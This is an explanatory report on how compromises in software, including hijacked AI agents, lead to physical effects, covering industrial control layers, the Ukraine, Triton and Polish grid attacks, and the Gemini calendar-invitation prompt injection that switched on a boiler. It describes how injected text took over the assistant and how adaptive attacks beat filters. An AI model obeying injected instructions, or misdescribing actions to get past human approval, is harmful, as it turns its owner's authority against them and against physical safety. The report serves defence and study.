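# Attack chains from software agents to physical machines: cases, control points and layered defences

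## How a software agent comes to move a machine

An attack chain is the series of steps by which a compromise in software leads to a physical effect, such as a pump stopping or a robot arm moving. Human intruders built such chains long before language models could operate other programs. Companies and researchers now connect AI models to heating systems, robots and industrial equipment, and intruders can use the same models in attacks. Whether a compromise causes harm depends largely on control points, which are places in the chain where a person, program or device can refuse, delay or undo the next step.

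### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, choosing its own steps towards a goal. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as breaking a human's goal into smaller tasks, planning their order and carrying them out one by one. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes them as running a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, in which the result of each action becomes new input for the model.

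A software agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a request for another program or device to do something, usually written as a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the values it needs. According to *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026), this format restricts an agent to named tools and structured arguments, so the software around it has less free prose to interpret. The model does not operate the machine directly. Ordinary software receives the text and may or may not carry out the request, and many of the useful control points are between the request and its execution.

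Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for linking models to outside programs and data. Hatami and colleagues list three risks at this connection: tool output that misleads the model, unvetted connectors, and credentials with more permissions than the task requires.

### One request, from sentence to boiler

An office manager might type "Have the second floor warm by eight tomorrow" to an assistant. The assistant's software can first check whether the manager is allowed to control the heating.

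The agent then reads the weather forecast and the room sensors. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes the model's role at this stage as translating the user's goal into tool calls. The model might decline an odd request, but it learns to refuse through training, and clever wording can get round that. A list of permitted tools is a firmer control, because an agent without a heating tool on its list cannot heat anything, whatever text the model produces. In *OptAgent* (2026), a framework with eleven specialised agents for building operations, a configuration file sets out which tools each agent may call. Designers can also make the software pause until the manager confirms the action.

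The next step is the tool, a small program that receives values such as "second floor, 21 degrees, from six o'clock" and can check them against fixed limits. *ThermoLLM* (2026) describes an example in a simulated five-zone building, where a language model proposes new target temperatures, or setpoints, every 15 minutes. The software accepts a heating setpoint only between 12 and 23.25 °C and a cooling setpoint only between 23.25 and 30 °C, and the heating setpoint must be lower than the cooling setpoint. If the model's answer is invalid, the software immediately uses fixed rules instead, without letting the model try again.

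The tool passes the request over the internet to a cloud service, which the equipment's manufacturer or a maintenance firm often runs. The service can reject a request if the credential is bad, the account has no rights over this building, or the settings change suspiciously often. It forwards the requests it accepts to a controller in the basement.

The rest of the chain is conventional control equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference from the US standards agency NIST, describes a control loop in three parts. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, and an actuator (a device that turns a signal into movement, heat or flow) acts on the process. In the office, the actuators are a valve motor and the boiler's burner. The controller can have its own limits and ignore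 a setpoint outside them. The boiler usually has a cut-out that stops the burner when the water gets too hot, regardless of where the request came from. The caretaker can also go downstairs and switch the whole system off.

Researchers have tried little of this in real buildings. Sawada and colleagues let a generative model choose setpoints in a working office from sensor data and workers' comfort reports, and reported energy savings of up to 47.92% and comfort gains of up to 26.36%. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026 and found no sustained deployment among them. Of the fifteen studies on heating and cooling control, twelve ran only in simulation, one used past data from a commercial building's system, and two reported on the office trial. That trial, which lasted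 about seven and a half weeks over two periods, provides the only evidence from live control of a real building among these studies. The review covers peer-reviewed research, so it offers little evidence about the consumer assistants that households already use to run their thermostats.

Neubauer and colleagues also sort systems by how decisions are divided between the model and a person. In the more cautious systems, the model recommends actions for a person to carry out, or drafts parameters for a person to review before use. Some systems let the model issue commands directly in low-stakes matters such as comfort temperatures. No study in the review let a model give safety-relevant commands, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight. Neubauer and colleagues call for hard limits outside the model and a fallback controller that works without it, but they found neither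 in the prototypes of the time. *ThermoLLM*, which appeared a few months after the review's cut-off, has both, though only in a simulator.

### The five links

An attacker who wanted to overheat the same office would need five things to go right.

- Entry is the way in: a stolen password, a message that the assistant will read, a device open to the internet.
- Takeover happens when something with the power to act, such as an account, a computer or an agent, starts working for the attacker.
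- Reach is the path from there to the equipment, through tools, networks and cloud services.
- Command is an instruction that the controller accepts.
- Physical effect is what the machine then does: it heats, moves, opens or stops.

A chain can break at any of these links, and public reports are often unclear about where it broke. An intruder who reads files on a water company's office network has achieved entry and takeover, which is a serious breach, but has not moved a valve. A single step can also complete several links. If a controller is directly on the internet with no password, anyone who finds it gains entry, takeover and reach at once.

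### Plant computers and their layers

Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, accounts and documents. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that run physical processes, and in the NIST guide it includes building automation as well as factories, railways and waterworks. The guide ranks human safety first in OT, whereas IT departments worry mainly about the confidentiality and integrity of data. An office can usually reboot a faulty machine or install a security update promptly, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead and test the update first. Plant equipment also often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Known weaknesses therefore last longer in plants, and some older equipment has no password protection.

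The main control device in OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Above the controllers sits supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which lets operators watch and command a plant, or hundreds of remote sites, from one room. SCADA matters to an attacker because it can send commands and because operators trust what its screens show. Stouffer and colleagues list false readings among the possible incidents, sent either to hide a change or to lead operators into taking the wrong action.

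A safety system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. It typically has its own sensors, logic and actuators. An interlock is a simpler device or fixed rule that makes a dangerous action impossible while a stated condition holds, as when a microwave oven will not run with its door open. An interlock made of wiring or metal cannot be disabled over the network, but one written into a controller's program can be disabled by any person or software able to change that program.

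Plants also rely on segmentation, dividing a network into zones with few, guarded crossings between them. The zones are usually based on the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* describes the model's six levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What sits there | Side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Company-wide services, usually in corporate data centres | IT |
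| 4 | The site's office network | IT |
| 3 | Monitoring and support for the whole site | OT |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process or production line | OT |
| 1 | Controllers | OT |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | OT |

Devices near the bottom have the most control over the process and the fewest security features, so they depend on the barriers above them. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at Level 1. Many plants add a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4 so that no traffic passes directly between office and plant. A stricter option is a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the plant and physically blocks anything from coming in.

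At an industry conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat argued that the model was essentially dead because "convergence killed it", meaning the merging of office and plant networks. Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was probably dead but defended the idea of layers. The SANS Institute favours keeping the model as a way of sorting devices by function. The office heating request supports part of Hegrat's case, since it goes straight from a cloud service to a controller, skipping the levels in between. For such equipment, the institute proposes a separate zone in which a device can reach only its own cloud service and the few local systems it needs.

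### Breaking in and causing a chosen effect

In 2011, analysts at the American defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of the phases of an intrusion. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) adapted it to plants and split it into two stages. Stage 1 resembles espionage. The intruders study the target, break in, set up lasting remote control and collect information until they have compromised the security of the control system. In Stage 2, they use what they learned to develop an attack for that particular installation and test it on similar or identical equipment before delivering it.

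The second stage is needed because an intruder with access to a controller does not yet know what it does. The intruder has to learn how the particular site is engineered, including which output runs the cooling pump, what the rest of the plant does when that pump stops, and how soon the safety system steps in. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way or keeping the option to attack again. They also warn against putting safety systems on the same network as ordinary controls, because that means less work for the attacker and fewer chances for defenders to notice the attack.

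The Havex malware gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, but as of 2015 nobody had documented any Stage 2 activity by its operators. Stuxnet, malware that was discovered in 2010, went through both stages and reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Investigators believe its makers collected data for years and came to know the control system at least as well as the engineers on site.

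Assante and Lee name some exceptions to the two-stage account. Intruders can skip Stage 1 if the plant has left equipment on the internet or if its files have already leaked from a supplier. They may also accidentally knock out a control network's communications just by searching it for devices.

A connected AI agent is another exception. The office assistant's heating tool already contains the process knowledge, because an engineer worked out which valve to open and how far, and wrapped the result in a call that takes a room and a temperature. Anyone who takes over the assistant can use that knowledge, but only within the tool's limits. Making the boiler do something the tool doesn't support would put them back in Stage 2.

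### Three roles for AI

AI can play three parts in these chains. In one, an outsider hijacks somebody else's AI assistant, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the lack of strict isolation between a model's governing instructions and the other text it receives. In a building, that other text might be an equipment manual or a maintenance order. Neubauer and colleagues found few designs that check where such material came from.

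An attacker can also use AI when the victim has no AI assistant. A model can help an intruder read technical documents or write code, and Hatami and colleagues describe cloned voices that could pass for an authorised operator. For physical harm, much depends on how far a model can supply the plant knowledge needed for Stage 2, because most intruders lack that knowledge.

Finally, an agent with legitimate access can do damage by mistake. Neubauer and colleagues describe output that is "executable but wrong", meaning that it runs without error but contains a false schedule or a wrong link between pieces of equipment. Ma and colleagues add that the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the physical conditions. They cite robot arms that applied too much force after misreading instructions such as "move quickly". Similarly, heating the second floor is harmless on most mornings, but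 not after a plumber has drained the pipes. These accidents involve no break-in or takeover, so passwords and firewalls do little to prevent them. Protection has to come from limits on the tool, the controller and the boiler itself.

### Defence in depth

No single control point is reliable enough to prevent harm on its own. Defence in depth means arranging several protective layers so that harm requires all of them to fail. Stouffer and colleagues group the layers under management, physical security, networks, hardware and software. One simple measure they recommend is leaving the key switch on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is reprogramming them, and an intruder cannot turn the key over the network.

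How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers can fail together. If the office manager approves a heating change based on the agent's own summary, a hijacked agent can defeat the approval step by describing the change falsely. Hatami and colleagues raise a related worry that fake audio or video could persuade a human to authorise something unsafe.

Speed also limits which checks can be used. The survey gives the example of a protective relay on an electricity grid that works in four-millisecond cycles, while one method of detecting fake recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That method is too slow to run inside the relay's loop, but it could still verify an operator's order before the order goes out.

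The last layer is people. Stouffer and colleagues recommend that plants be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation, in which staff run the plant by hand because its computers can no longer be trusted. Manual operation requires working hand controls and staff who have practised using them.

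## Three attacks by human hackers: Ukraine 2015, Saudi Arabia 2017, Poland 2025

Intruders completed whole attack chains, from the first break-in to a change in a machine's state, years before language models were involved in such attacks. Stuxnet is the best-known early case. Three later attacks, on Ukrainian electricity companies, a Saudi refinery and Polish energy sites, left enough evidence to show roughly how long the work took and where defenders could have stopped it. All three were planned and run by people, so they provide a baseline for judging later cases in which AI took part.

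### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine lost power for several hours. Intruders struck the three companies within 30 minutes of each other and took at least 27 substations offline. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts. Assante and Lee, who co-wrote the report, found that the attack went through both stages of their model.

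The intruders appear to have entered the companies' office networks more than six months before the attack, by emailing employees documents that contained malware. They collected passwords there and used legitimate accounts, which made them hard to distinguish from employees. They then reached the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password. On the day of the attack, they took over the dispatchers' workstations, locked the dispatchers out and used the SCADA software to open circuit breakers at the substations.

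The attackers cut the power by operating the companies' control software directly. Some early reports blamed two pieces of malware found at the companies, but according to E-ISAC, neither was capable of causing the outage. The malware only helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery. The command link needed no special code because, as with the office assistant's heating tool, engineers had already built the necessary commands into the software, and whoever controlled the workstation could use them.

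The intruders worked hard to delay the repair. They disabled communication devices at the substations so that dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely, even after recovering their workstations. They also wiped computers, tampered with at least one company's backup power supply, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies restored service within hours by switching to manual operation. Opening a breaker does not damage it, so a person at the substation can close it again. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover, and when the US Department of Homeland Security reported on the attack two months later, the companies were still running their networks under constraints. E-ISAC rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a very small share of the country's consumers.

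Defenders had more than six months to notice the intruders, but nobody seems to have been monitoring the control networks for unusual activity. A second login step on the remote-access connections would have made stolen passwords less useful. The SCADA software could also have required confirmation before opening a breaker, or limited each workstation to one part of the grid, so that an intruder who controlled one workstation could not switch off every substation the company ran.

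### Saudi Arabia, 2017

The intruders in the second case reached the safety controllers at a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. These controllers are supposed to work when everything else has failed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and a 2019 investigation by E&E News both identify the site as Petro Rabigh. Researchers call the malware Triton or Trisis, after the Triconex controllers it attacked, made by the French company Schneider Electric.

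According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders had broken in through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. They may have been there much longer. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the intruders spent at least a year on the corporate network before gaining access to the safety system.

On 2 June one safety controller shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the stoppage to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days with the intruders still in its network. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the refinery stayed down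 for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. The shutdowns caused no physical damage.

#### Why the plant stopped

The safety controllers run their program on several processors at once and check that the copies agree. After the intruders' changes, that check failed, and the controllers shut the process down. Engineers call this failing safe. They design equipment so that its own faults, such as a loss of power, a broken wire or a failed self-check, lead to the safe state. For example, a fuel valve can have a spring that pushes it shut and a motor or magnet that needs power to hold it open, so that any loss of power stops the fuel.

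E&E News compares the Triconex equipment to a household circuit breaker, "designed to act, not to warn". At Petro Rabigh, it triggered an expensive shutdown even though nobody there had noticed the intrusion or knew of any danger.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware's designers wanted the safety systems to stop working while the plant appeared to run normally. An intruder could then have pushed the process past its limits with nothing to stop it. Julian Gutmanis, who led the on-site investigation according to E&E News's sources, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

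The fail-safe shutdown seems to have resulted from a mistake by the attackers. People who spoke to E&E News thought the attackers had not meant to cause it and had wanted to keep their access until the right moment. Better-written malware might have passed the self-check. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed Triton's capabilities in test environments. A controller can fail safe only when it detects a fault, and it may not detect one if a replacement program runs smoothly while ignoring dangerous readings.

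Failing safe also works best where stopping is harmless. A refinery that stops loses money, but when an electricity distributor or a heating plant stops in winter, people go without light or heat. An attacker may therefore want to cause the shutdown that engineers chose as the safe state for the machinery.

#### What the network connection cost

A plant has a safety system so that an accident requires two separate failures, one in the ordinary controls and another in the safety equipment. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders could move from the office network to the plant network and then to the workstation that programs the safety controllers. Investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system. One group could therefore cause both failures, a risk Assante and Lee had warned about two years earlier.

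The intruders could overwrite only those controllers that staff had left in programming mode. Turning the physical keys back to "Run", as Stouffer and colleagues advise, would also have been a cheap way to stop them from doing this over the network. Jeffries and colleagues recommend an alarm that sounds whenever a controller enters programming mode. They also favour protections that are less vulnerable or immune to cyberattack, such as relay-based safety logic, pressure relief valves and dikes to contain hazardous material.

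In its advice on Triton and a related campaign, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) urged energy companies to separate office networks from industrial ones and to require more than a password at login. Petro Rabigh's experience suggests doing this early. The company added a second login step after the August shutdown, but intruders already inside its corporate network changed the phone numbers on file to capture the login codes.

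The U.S. Department of Justice has charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, over the attack. No court has tested the allegations. The indictment also accuses Gladkikh and unnamed others of researching similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and trying, without success, to break into their owner's computers.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, described the attacks a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added another victim, a smaller heat and power plant serving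 about 50,000 residents. The attackers got much further at some sites than at others.

#### The wind and solar farms

At the farms, the attackers damaged controllers and communication equipment in the substations that link each site to the grid. The grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because the turbines and solar panels could run without the ruined controllers, which handled monitoring and remote commands. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection devices, which detect and isolate electrical faults.

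CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put electricity generation at risk, but does not explain why generation continued undisturbed. The attackers may not have known how to stop it, or may not have tried. According to analyses that CERT Polska cites, the Polish power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped at once.

Every site allowed remote access over the internet without a second login step, and many devices still had their default passwords. Where staff had changed the password on the operators' computers, the attackers failed to break in and those computers survived.

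#### The large heat plant

Suspicious activity at the large plant went back to March 2025. Intruders stole passwords and studied the industrial automation systems, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible in the spring and in the winter. On 29 December, attackers launched data-destroying software across the plant's computers. It had already started on more than 100 machines when ordinary office-type security software detected changes to decoy files, which exist only to raise an alarm when altered, and halted the destruction. The attackers tried again that day with a modified version and failed, and no physical effect was reported.

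#### The smaller heat plant

The attackers reached the smaller plant through a wind farm that had no direct relationship with it. Grid companies communicate with scattered energy sites over private mobile networks, which the industry had treated as closed and safe. This network's settings let any connected device contact any other. The attackers used the wind farm's equipment to find a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control network. CERT Polska believes this is the first real attack to use such a route, and found that the same settings are common in Poland.

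The attackers began exploring the mobile network on 18 December and spent about a week studying the plant's systems. They failed to log in to the plant's main firewall, but they had already bypassed it. At about seven in the morning on 29 December, they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them.

At about half past seven, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading the programs from backups. The intruders stayed in the network until after ten. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Good backups and the operators' quick response kept the physical effect small after every earlier control point had failed.

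Because maintenance work was under way, the plant's operators assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because of the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. Resetting the controllers had restored the plant sooner but erased their logs, and the attackers had wiped much of the rest. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the investigators succeeded only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a factory reset.

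The Saudi refinery had made a similar misjudgement in June 2017. In Ukraine, by contrast, the SANS analysts at first doubted the government's claim, because industrial companies often blame hackers for ordinary breakdowns. Both kinds of error make these attacks hard to count. Some successful attacks may still be listed in maintenance records as equipment faults.

#### How close it came, and who did it

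A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings on the wind and solar farms do not support that claim. The figure matches the number of customers who depend on the large plant for heat, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes the threat as a loss of heating, which would still have been serious in freezing weather.

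In July 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). CERT Polska's follow-up does not say who attacked the smaller plant. The U.S. Department of Justice had earlier charged three Center 16 officers over the Havex malware and later break-ins at energy companies. It alleges that this activity ran from 2012 to 2017 and gave Russia the ability to do damage when it chose. CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack that anyone had publicly attributed to the group. If the attributions are right, a unit that had spent years gaining access to energy companies had begun using such access for sabotage.

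### Skills, staff and months

| Attack | Time from entry to effect | Links completed | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, three distributors | More than six months | All five | About 225,000 customers without power for hours |
| Saudi refinery | At least a month to the first shutdown, possibly over a year | All five, though the effect was probably unintended | Two shutdowns, of seven and ten days |
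| Polish wind and solar farms | Three weeks or more at some sites | Entry, takeover, reach, and commands that disabled equipment | Remote control lost, generation unaffected |
| Large Polish heat plant | Up to nine months of intrusion | Entry and takeover | None reported |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | 11 days | All five | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly |

No public source gives the number of people behind any of these attacks, so the effort has to be inferred from what they did. In Ukraine, each of the three companies used a different control system, and the intruders learned to operate all of them. Striking all three companies within half an hour probably took several people at keyboards. E-ISAC has high confidence that the intruders tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. It was more impressed by their patience in studying the companies and their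 ability to coordinate a strike on several sites than by any of their tools.

The Saudi attack needed rarer skills. The attackers wrote malware for one model of safety controller running one version of its software, and exploited a flaw that the manufacturer did not know about. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric described them as having "unlimited resources". The security firm FireEye thought that several teams at the Russian institute might have taken part, although it had no direct proof that the institute built the malware. The attack was discovered because of a fault in the malware.

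The smaller Polish plant took less effort to attack. The intruders needed 11 days, got in with a factory-default password, and stopped the controllers without having to understand how a steam turbine behaves at different pressures. They failed to connect to several motor drives because they had not studied them properly. Part of the destruction at this plant and at the wind and solar farms seems to have run from scripts, which helped the intruders hit many sites in one day.

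The effort and resources an attack requires therefore depend heavily on the effect the attacker wants, as Assante and Lee had argued. Stopping a machine took days of preparation in Poland. The failed attempt to disable a refinery's safety system unnoticed took specialists, at least several months and probably access to similar equipment.

AI seems most likely to reduce the skilled labour these attacks require. A model can help with documents and code and explain unfamiliar control software, and several copies can work on different sites at once. This would matter more for an attack like Triton than for one like the attack on the smaller Polish plant, which required little expertise. AI would do less to shorten tests on real equipment, which run at the speed of the machinery.

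The only reported trace of AI in the three attacks is a data-destroying script that CERT Polska thinks a language model largely wrote. The attackers used the script at the Polish manufacturing company, which had no connection to the energy sites. Its method of overwriting files was apparently meant to save time, but it was considerably slower than overwriting the whole file.

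## The calendar invitation that switched on a boiler, 2025

The intruders in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland had to break into their victims' networks before they could operate anything. In 2025 Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion in Haifa and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach operated the lights, shutters and boiler of a flat in Tel Aviv by sending a calendar invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how text in the invitation hijacked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can read its user's calendar and control smart-home devices. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), they believed this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

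### From invitation to boiler

The attack chain began with a meeting invitation whose title contained instructions the researchers had written for Gemini. They needed the target's email address, and the target's calendar had to accept invitations from the sender.

The takeover began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini consisted of a central model, called the orchestrator, and specialised agents for the calendar, email, the home and other services. The calendar agent fetched the events and passed them, including the title of the hostile invitation, to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then acted on the stranger's text as if it came from the user.

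Google had built barriers between the agents. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working material private and shared only its output. But the hostile text was part of the output, so it reached the orchestrator. The orchestrator had access to the home agent, so the attack could reach that agent too.

The command was an ordinary smart-home request under the user's own account, and the devices could not distinguish it from one the user had intended. The boiler started, the lights switched, and the shutters on four windows rolled up. As with the office assistant, the tool already contained the knowledge needed to run the boiler. The researchers put the preparation time at less than a day, while the attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant had needed 11 days from entry to effect.

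### A stranger's text with the owner's authority

Gemini read text from a stranger while it had permission to act for its owner. Computer scientists call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. Language models are prone to this because developer instructions, user requests and tool results all enter the model as one sequence of text, so one part can imitate another (Wang, Li and colleagues, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026).

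Security engineers solved a similar problem in databases, where attackers used to type commands into web forms, by letting programmers send commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. The security specialist Bruce Schneier concludes that no one can block prompt injections "as a class" without new fundamental science (Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*).

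Telling a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work either. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user wants a summary, but should send the report if the user has told it to follow the document's instructions.

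Nassi and colleagues call their attacks promptware, meaning text, images or audio that work like malware by manipulating a language model. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide such attacks into seven stages, from initial access to the final action, with steps such as lasting changes to an assistant's memory and spread to other systems. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, according to the abstract, or at least 15, according to the introduction.

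### Fourteen scenarios

The home devices account for three of the 14 scenarios in the Gemini study. The researchers sorted the scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each, first without and then with the defences they proposed.

| Class | Scenario | Risk as found | Risk with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning (affects one conversation) | Abusive content | High | Low |
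| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning (affects later conversations) | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse (uses the agent that read the hostile text) | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation (starts a different agent) | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| | Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
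| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation (starts another app on the phone) | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

The researchers carried out 11 of the 14 scenarios themselves. They argued from related results that phishing and the worm would work, and took the disinformation case from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Ten of the scenarios (71%) rate high or above, although the paper gives 73%.

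Each rating combines impact with likelihood, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of the scores for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the attacker's equipment, expertise and preparation time. Most scenarios average 2.5, which counts as "very likely".

The lower ratings are estimates, and they do not measure Google's fixes. They assume five defences:

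- stricter isolation between agents
- fixed checks on inputs and outputs
- a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside material
- user confirmation when outside material is involved
- limits on how many tools one request can set off

The researchers judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. Those assumptions bring the average down to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "unlikely". If preparation took a few weeks instead of months, the score would move up a band and the risk from opened windows would rise from "medium" to "high".

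### How serious the attacks were

Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that prompt injection attacks in the real world were "exceedingly rare" and that no malicious hackers had exploited these flaws. Wen said the company took them "extremely seriously". In its formal statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", even though the attacks had moved real shutters through a product in public use.

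Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default settings on who could add invitations to the calendar. They replied that some of the attacks had started with an email subject or a document title instead. That reply does not apply to the boiler attack, because the paper lists a calendar invitation as the route for all three home-device scenarios. The paper does argue that most users probably keep the permissive setting, and that a spouse, colleague or former friend could get past a stricter one.

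Both sides can be right because they measure different things. The researchers' likelihood score reflects how hard an attack is but not how many people are trying it, so "very likely" in their ratings is closer to "very easy". As more assistants gain control of valuable things, attackers have more reason to try, so a low count from 2025 is little reason to expect few attacks in later years.

The ratings also reflect privacy more than physical danger. Privacy has the highest impact score in all six scenarios rated very high or critical. The researchers rated opening the windows critical because someone could photograph the occupant, and one step lower for safety because a burglar could climb in. The burglary argument is weaker if, as Wired describes, the devices were shutters over the windows. The researchers rated the boiler only "moderate" for safety. They reserved the top safety score for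 life-threatening outcomes, such as hijacking a moving car, and gave it to none of the 14 scenarios.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported the flaws on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five defences in addition to training the model to resist attacks. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Text added around this material instructs the model to stick to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm some risky actions, and notifies the user after blocking an attack. Nassi and colleagues say these defences were missing or ineffective when they ran their tests.

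Nassi, Cohen and Yair also published Google's full statement on the study's website. Google says in it that it extended user confirmation to potentially risky operations involving device control, which is the change most relevant to the boiler. It also says that it reran the researchers' attacks and many variations, and that its defences held, but it gives no success rates.

Other attacks could still start with a calendar invitation. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had found a flaw, already fixed, that let text in an invitation's description make Gemini expose private meeting details.

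By April 2026 Google was managing its fixed rules through a central policy engine. The rules cover user confirmation, link cleaning, and which tools may follow one another, and staff can change them faster than they can retrain a model. Google also generates variants of known attacks to retrain its classifiers. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and reports, again without figures, that the Gemini model has become better at ignoring injected instructions.

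### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter blocks or removes incoming text that looks like a hostile instruction. It usually requires no effort from the user, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injection*, point out that an attacker must then deceive two systems instead of one, and that both can fail.

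The results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Google warned that attackers who adapt to basic defences can make them ineffective (The Hacker News, 2025). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Newer models resist familiar attacks much better. Chang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as an office assistant against 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used test set. The model resisted all of them with no added defence. They then created a new variant of each attack to cover types missing from the originals. Seven of the 40 variants succeeded, and three succeeded when either of two filters was in place.

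The agent completed 40% of its users' tasks when a small detector model filtered its input, presumably because the detector also blocked harmless material. It completed 90% with the other filter, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to find and remove injected instructions. A third defence compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, an idea related to one of the five defences behind Nassi and colleagues' lower ratings. It let through eight of the 40 variants, one more than got through with no defence.

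Differences of one or two cases in 40 mean little. Even so, a defence that let three attacks in 40 succeed would protect a machine poorly, since an attacker can easily send another invitation.

### Asking the user

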